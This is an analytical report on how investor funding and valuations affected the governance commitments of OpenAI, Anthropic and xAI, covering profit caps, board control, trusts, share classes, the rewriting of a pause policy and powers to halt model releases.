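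Recipients may also be reluctant to criticise the company whose shares pay for their work. The Public Benefit Fund is tied even more closely to growth, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the listing price. The first 50% rise would put the shares at $124.50, and on 4 December they peaked 33 cents below that. Reaching that price could increase the fund from $70 billion to about $150 billion, so even people who care only about the fund's good works have a reason to want a higher valuation.

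OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held about 26% of OpenAI, worth roughly $130 billion. If the two 2026 funding rounds diluted its stake proportionally, it held about 22% by November, worth $275 billion at the new valuation.

The OpenAI Foundation initially pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. It set no deadline and didn't say how it would divide the money between the two. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion on these and other causes over the following year, which is about 0.4% of what its stake was worth in November. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the foundation is a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

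## How funding terms change governance commitments

The OpenAI Foundation owns ordinary shares because OpenAI gave up an earlier arrangement that limited investors' profits and promised everything above the limit to the non-profit. Investors had made some of their money conditional on that change. Other labs have also loosened or rewritten their commitments while raising money, but the link between the funding and the changes has seldom been so clear.

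### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The non-profit controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

The cap was meant for a future in which AI could do most human work and its owner made almost unlimited profits. It would never apply in a more ordinary future. Suppose the caps together entitle investors and staff to $1.2 trillion (an invented figure). The table compares what the non-profit would get under the cap with the value of a 22% stake, roughly what the foundation held in November 2026.

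| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 22% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $220 billion |
| $2 trillion | $800 billion | $440 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

In this example, the foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.5 trillion, and better off with the cap if OpenAI is worth more. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row. Even so, replacing the cap gave investors most of the gains from the extreme success the cap had been designed for.

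OpenAI had already loosened the cap. The *Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to raise it tenfold in under 13 years.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board's duty was to the non-profit's mission. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, and nobody had the legal power to overrule the board.

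When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, staff were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion. Press reports suggested that the sale might not go ahead without him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back within four days and that most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

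The share sale probably helped Altman, but nobody can say how much. Many employees also admired him or thought the board had handled the matter badly, and Microsoft's offer would have been a serious threat at any valuation. An independent review later found that the directors had acted over a breakdown in trust, not over concerns about AI safety, so the crisis doesn't show investors forcing out a board that was trying to stop a dangerous model.

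A board's legal powers are of little use if using them makes the company collapse. A high valuation makes this problem worse because the staff whose cooperation the board needs have more money to lose.

### Investments that required a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure as a more conventional for-profit within two years. Half of the $40 billion SoftBank deal of March 2025 also depended on restructuring. Together, these terms put $26.6 billion at risk, more than three-quarters of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

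OpenAI gave the same reason publicly in December 2024, writing that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control.

These terms leave little doubt that the funding and restructuring were connected, but they don't show who wanted the change most. OpenAI's executives and staff also stood to gain from uncapped shares in a company that could list on the stock market. An executive who wants a new structure may welcome a deadline from investors, because it puts pressure on anyone who might object.

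The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object to its restructuring because they oversee charities' assets. Former employees and academics urged them to object. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The company completed the restructuring that October.

| | Before | Proposed in December 2024 | Final structure |
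|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | non-profit | shareholders | non-profit, which appoints and removes every director |
| Investors' profits | capped | uncapped | uncapped |
| Non-profit's claim | everything above the caps | shares | 26% of the shares, and a right to more |

As part of the final agreement, a memorandum with California's attorney general lets the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions.

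SoftBank still made its final payment in December 2025, even though the attorneys general had preserved the non-profit's control. Investors evidently cared more about removing the profit cap than about ending that control, or at least weren't prepared to walk away over it.

That part may come under pressure again. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure prevents it from listing at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. So far, journalists have attributed OpenAI's trouble raising money in autumn 2026 to other causes, such as falling AI shares.

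### Anthropic's non-voting shares and its trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their company as a public benefit corporation. It gave its largest technology investors non-voting shares. Court documents from 2025 showed that Google owned 14%, could not own more than 15%, and had no board seat. The contracts published with Anthropic's prospectus limit Amazon's stake to 12%, according to Rijo.

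Google and Amazon had their own reasons to accept non-voting shares. Britain's competition authority examined both partnerships in 2024 and decided against a full merger investigation. That decision would have been less likely if the investors had held large blocks of votes. With voting shares, Amazon might also have had to record part of Anthropic's losses instead of large gains. The non-voting shares protect Anthropic's independence, but they don't prove that Anthropic bargained hard for them.

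In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people who would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

Anthropic's investors kept a way to get rid of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" for their interests. The required majority was to rise over time, as the technology became more powerful.

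The trust was slow to use its power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that under the company's 2024 charter, the trustees would be able to choose three of five directors from November 2024. But their appointees didn't become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, joined the board. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. The trust still hadn't filled his seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

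Nothing suggests that investors caused the delays. The trustees may have wanted to choose directors carefully, or they may have seen no urgent reason to outvote the founders. Either way, Anthropic raised most of its money while the trust had not yet used its right to appoint a majority of the board.

Keeping the trust separate from the company has also been hard. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

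### Money from the Gulf

In 2024 Anthropic reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy its shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, citing national security. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Wired* obtained the message and published parts of it in July 2025.

Amodei wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without this money. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

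He tried to limit what the investors could get in return. Anthropic would seek purely financial investments, and he still opposed building large AI training centres in the region because they would give authoritarian governments control over the technology. But he acknowledged that the prospect of money in future rounds could give investors "soft power" even without formal rights.

Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's round that September, and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in 2026. Amodei's message shows the company relaxing a principle because it needed capital, and it is unusually good evidence because he was explaining an unpopular decision to his own staff. However, no investor is known to have asked Anthropic to change its governance.

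### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. In Anthropic's words, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. The February 2026 version replaced this requirement with a much narrower commitment.

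| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training until they are | Anthropic decides case by case |
| What rivals do | no general exception for competition | Anthropic commits to a delay only if it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe |
| Strongest safeguards | Anthropic promises to have them in place | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry and says separately what it will do alone |
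| Public reporting | evaluations and safeguards for each level | regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a published list of safety goals |

Anthropic's three main reasons were that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan denied in *Time* that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

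The change is defensible. If executives don't intend to pause alone, a rule that requires it gives them a reason to judge each new model to be just below the threshold. A policy they mean to follow may produce more honest risk assessments. The new reports also give outsiders more to check.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, since a company without competitors would lose little by waiting. Anthropic removed the promise for cases where rivals are pressing ahead, which was the situation it was in. Some staff had also understood the promise as binding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage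 mode" because safety methods weren't keeping up with the technology.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, argues that fundraising and competition influence the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Anthropic published the new policy 12 days after announcing its round at a $380 billion valuation, but no known term of that round required it. Anthropic raised money so often that the timing alone is very weak evidence that the round influenced the policy.

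Anthropic's higher valuation made a pause more expensive. At 3.4% of the company's value, a three-month delay would have cost shareholders about $136 million in 2023 and $13 billion in February 2026. By then, the company had also begun to sign computing contracts that it would have to pay for during a pause. Commercial pressure is therefore plausible as one cause, though Anthropic's stated reasons are about competitors, not investors.

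### Who votes since the listing

Anthropic's prospectus divides its stock into five classes. Anthropic calls the arrangement "novel".

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | one per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | yes |
| N | mainly strategic investors such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires them | yes |
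| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | none |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects a majority of the board | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | none |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose them. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director, but outside investors no longer have their own representative.

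The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about 9% of the fully diluted company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that the founders would have had a limited say without special shares. The Class F shares let them keep control even after giving away most of their stock, and Anthropic can't dilute their majority by issuing more shares.

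If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears once the founder group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace it all at once.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the trust. Previously, a large enough majority of all stockholders could do this, so the listing seems to have moved the power from investors to insiders. The trust is now safer from a fund that wants faster profits but more exposed to the people it is supposed to oversee.

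Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the founders and staff who can overrule them have very large ones. According to Rijo, staff lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. An employee who left for a rival lab over a safety dispute would therefore lose any say in protecting the trust.

The listing made the arrangement easier to examine. Four days before Anthropic filed, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Anthropic then had to publish the trust agreement with its prospectus, which it had not done while raising tens of billions of dollars as a private company.

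### Who could stop a release

At Anthropic, the board oversees the two executives who judge a model's risks, and it can dismiss the chief executive. The trust appointed both directors on the board's safety and risk committee. But Frazier studied the prospectus and found no explicit rule that a decision about a dangerous model must go to the board.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees of its trust no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and some risk reports need their approval. To stop a release, they would otherwise have to persuade their directors or replace them, and the release might happen first.

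Public shareholders can do almost nothing to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma found that investors must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case. If about 8 billion shares count towards the total, they would need 800 million, worth $66 billion at the listing price. Nobody who bought in the offering could qualify before November 2027.

Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think its directors have failed to balance profit against the public purpose. But courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike that balance, and people who own no shares can't sue on this ground.

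If stopping a release delayed all of Anthropic's profits by three months, each founder would lose about $680 million on paper, or $136 million if they honour their charitable pledges. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the main argument for giving them more direct power over releases.

Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue voluntarily. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that it chose not to develop "commercially attractive offerings" such as image and video generators because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. This shows that Anthropic's leaders can refuse to develop a product, but not that anyone else could force them to do so.

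OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more explicit power to halt a model's release. Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily makes release decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, which gives him some distance from the business. But many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

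The foundation also has more to lose than Anthropic's trust does. A 3.4% fall in OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would cost the foundation about $9 billion. OpenAI presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decision, so outsiders don't know whether the committee would stop a model that Altman wanted to release.

### xAI and the strength of the evidence

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. By 9 May 2024 xAI had given up that status, and less than three weeks later it announced a $6 billion funding round. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission in favour of profit. CNBC reported xAI's change in status more than a year after it happened, citing state records.

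xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it, and no investor is known to have asked for the change. Investors were buying shares in Anthropic, which kept that status, so xAI is very unlikely to have needed to drop it to raise money. Musk may have seen no benefit in keeping it.

The table sorts the cases from the strongest link to funding to the weakest.

| Change | Link to funding | Kind of evidence |
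|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed its profit cap | investors could reclaim or withhold $26.6 billion | contract condition, and OpenAI's stated reason |
| Google and Amazon took Anthropic shares without votes | the limits were part of the investment | contract term that protected the company |
| Anthropic accepted Gulf money | Amodei told staff the company needed the capital | stated reason |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | it had just raised $30 billion | timing; the stated reason was competition |
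| Altman returned to OpenAI | staff were about to sell shares | timing, with an obvious motive |
| xAI gave up its public benefit status | it announced a funding round soon afterwards | timing alone |

Private contracts are usually secret, so some cases near the bottom may have stronger links that nobody has reported. OpenAI's conditions became known through press reports and SoftBank's disclosures.

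### When investors compete for shares

A high valuation can also protect a lab's commitments. If investors are eager to buy, founders can refuse terms they don't like. Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders generally couldn't affect the outcome of any vote, and institutions still ordered far more shares than they could get.

Buyers of technology shares often accept weak votes, which makes this less remarkable. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with several classes also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the most votes, so the share structure may not have caused the better returns.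 Still, buyers had little reason to expect Anthropic's structure to lose them money.

OpenAI's October 2024 round reportedly attracted more money than the company wanted, but OpenAI still accepted investors' condition that it remove its profit cap. The difference from Anthropic may be that OpenAI's executives also wanted to remove the cap, whereas Anthropic's founders wanted to keep control. Bargaining power protects a commitment only if the people who have that power want to keep the commitment. Musk also has firm control of SpaceX, and xAI had lost its public benefit status long before it became part of that company.

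Anthropic's founders used their position to secure votes for themselves rather than to restore the promise to pause or give the trust a direct veto over releases. At the market debut, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). If he is right about the founders, their 50.1% is a strong safeguard, but outside shareholders have no votes to stop them if the founders' views change.

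Unlike a policy that executives can rewrite, the founders' votes don't depend on the share price. Anthropic obtained them when demand was strong, and they would survive a crash. But a crash could leave the company short of money for its $900 billion of computing commitments. New investors or lenders could then insist on changes before they paid, much as OpenAI's did in 2024.
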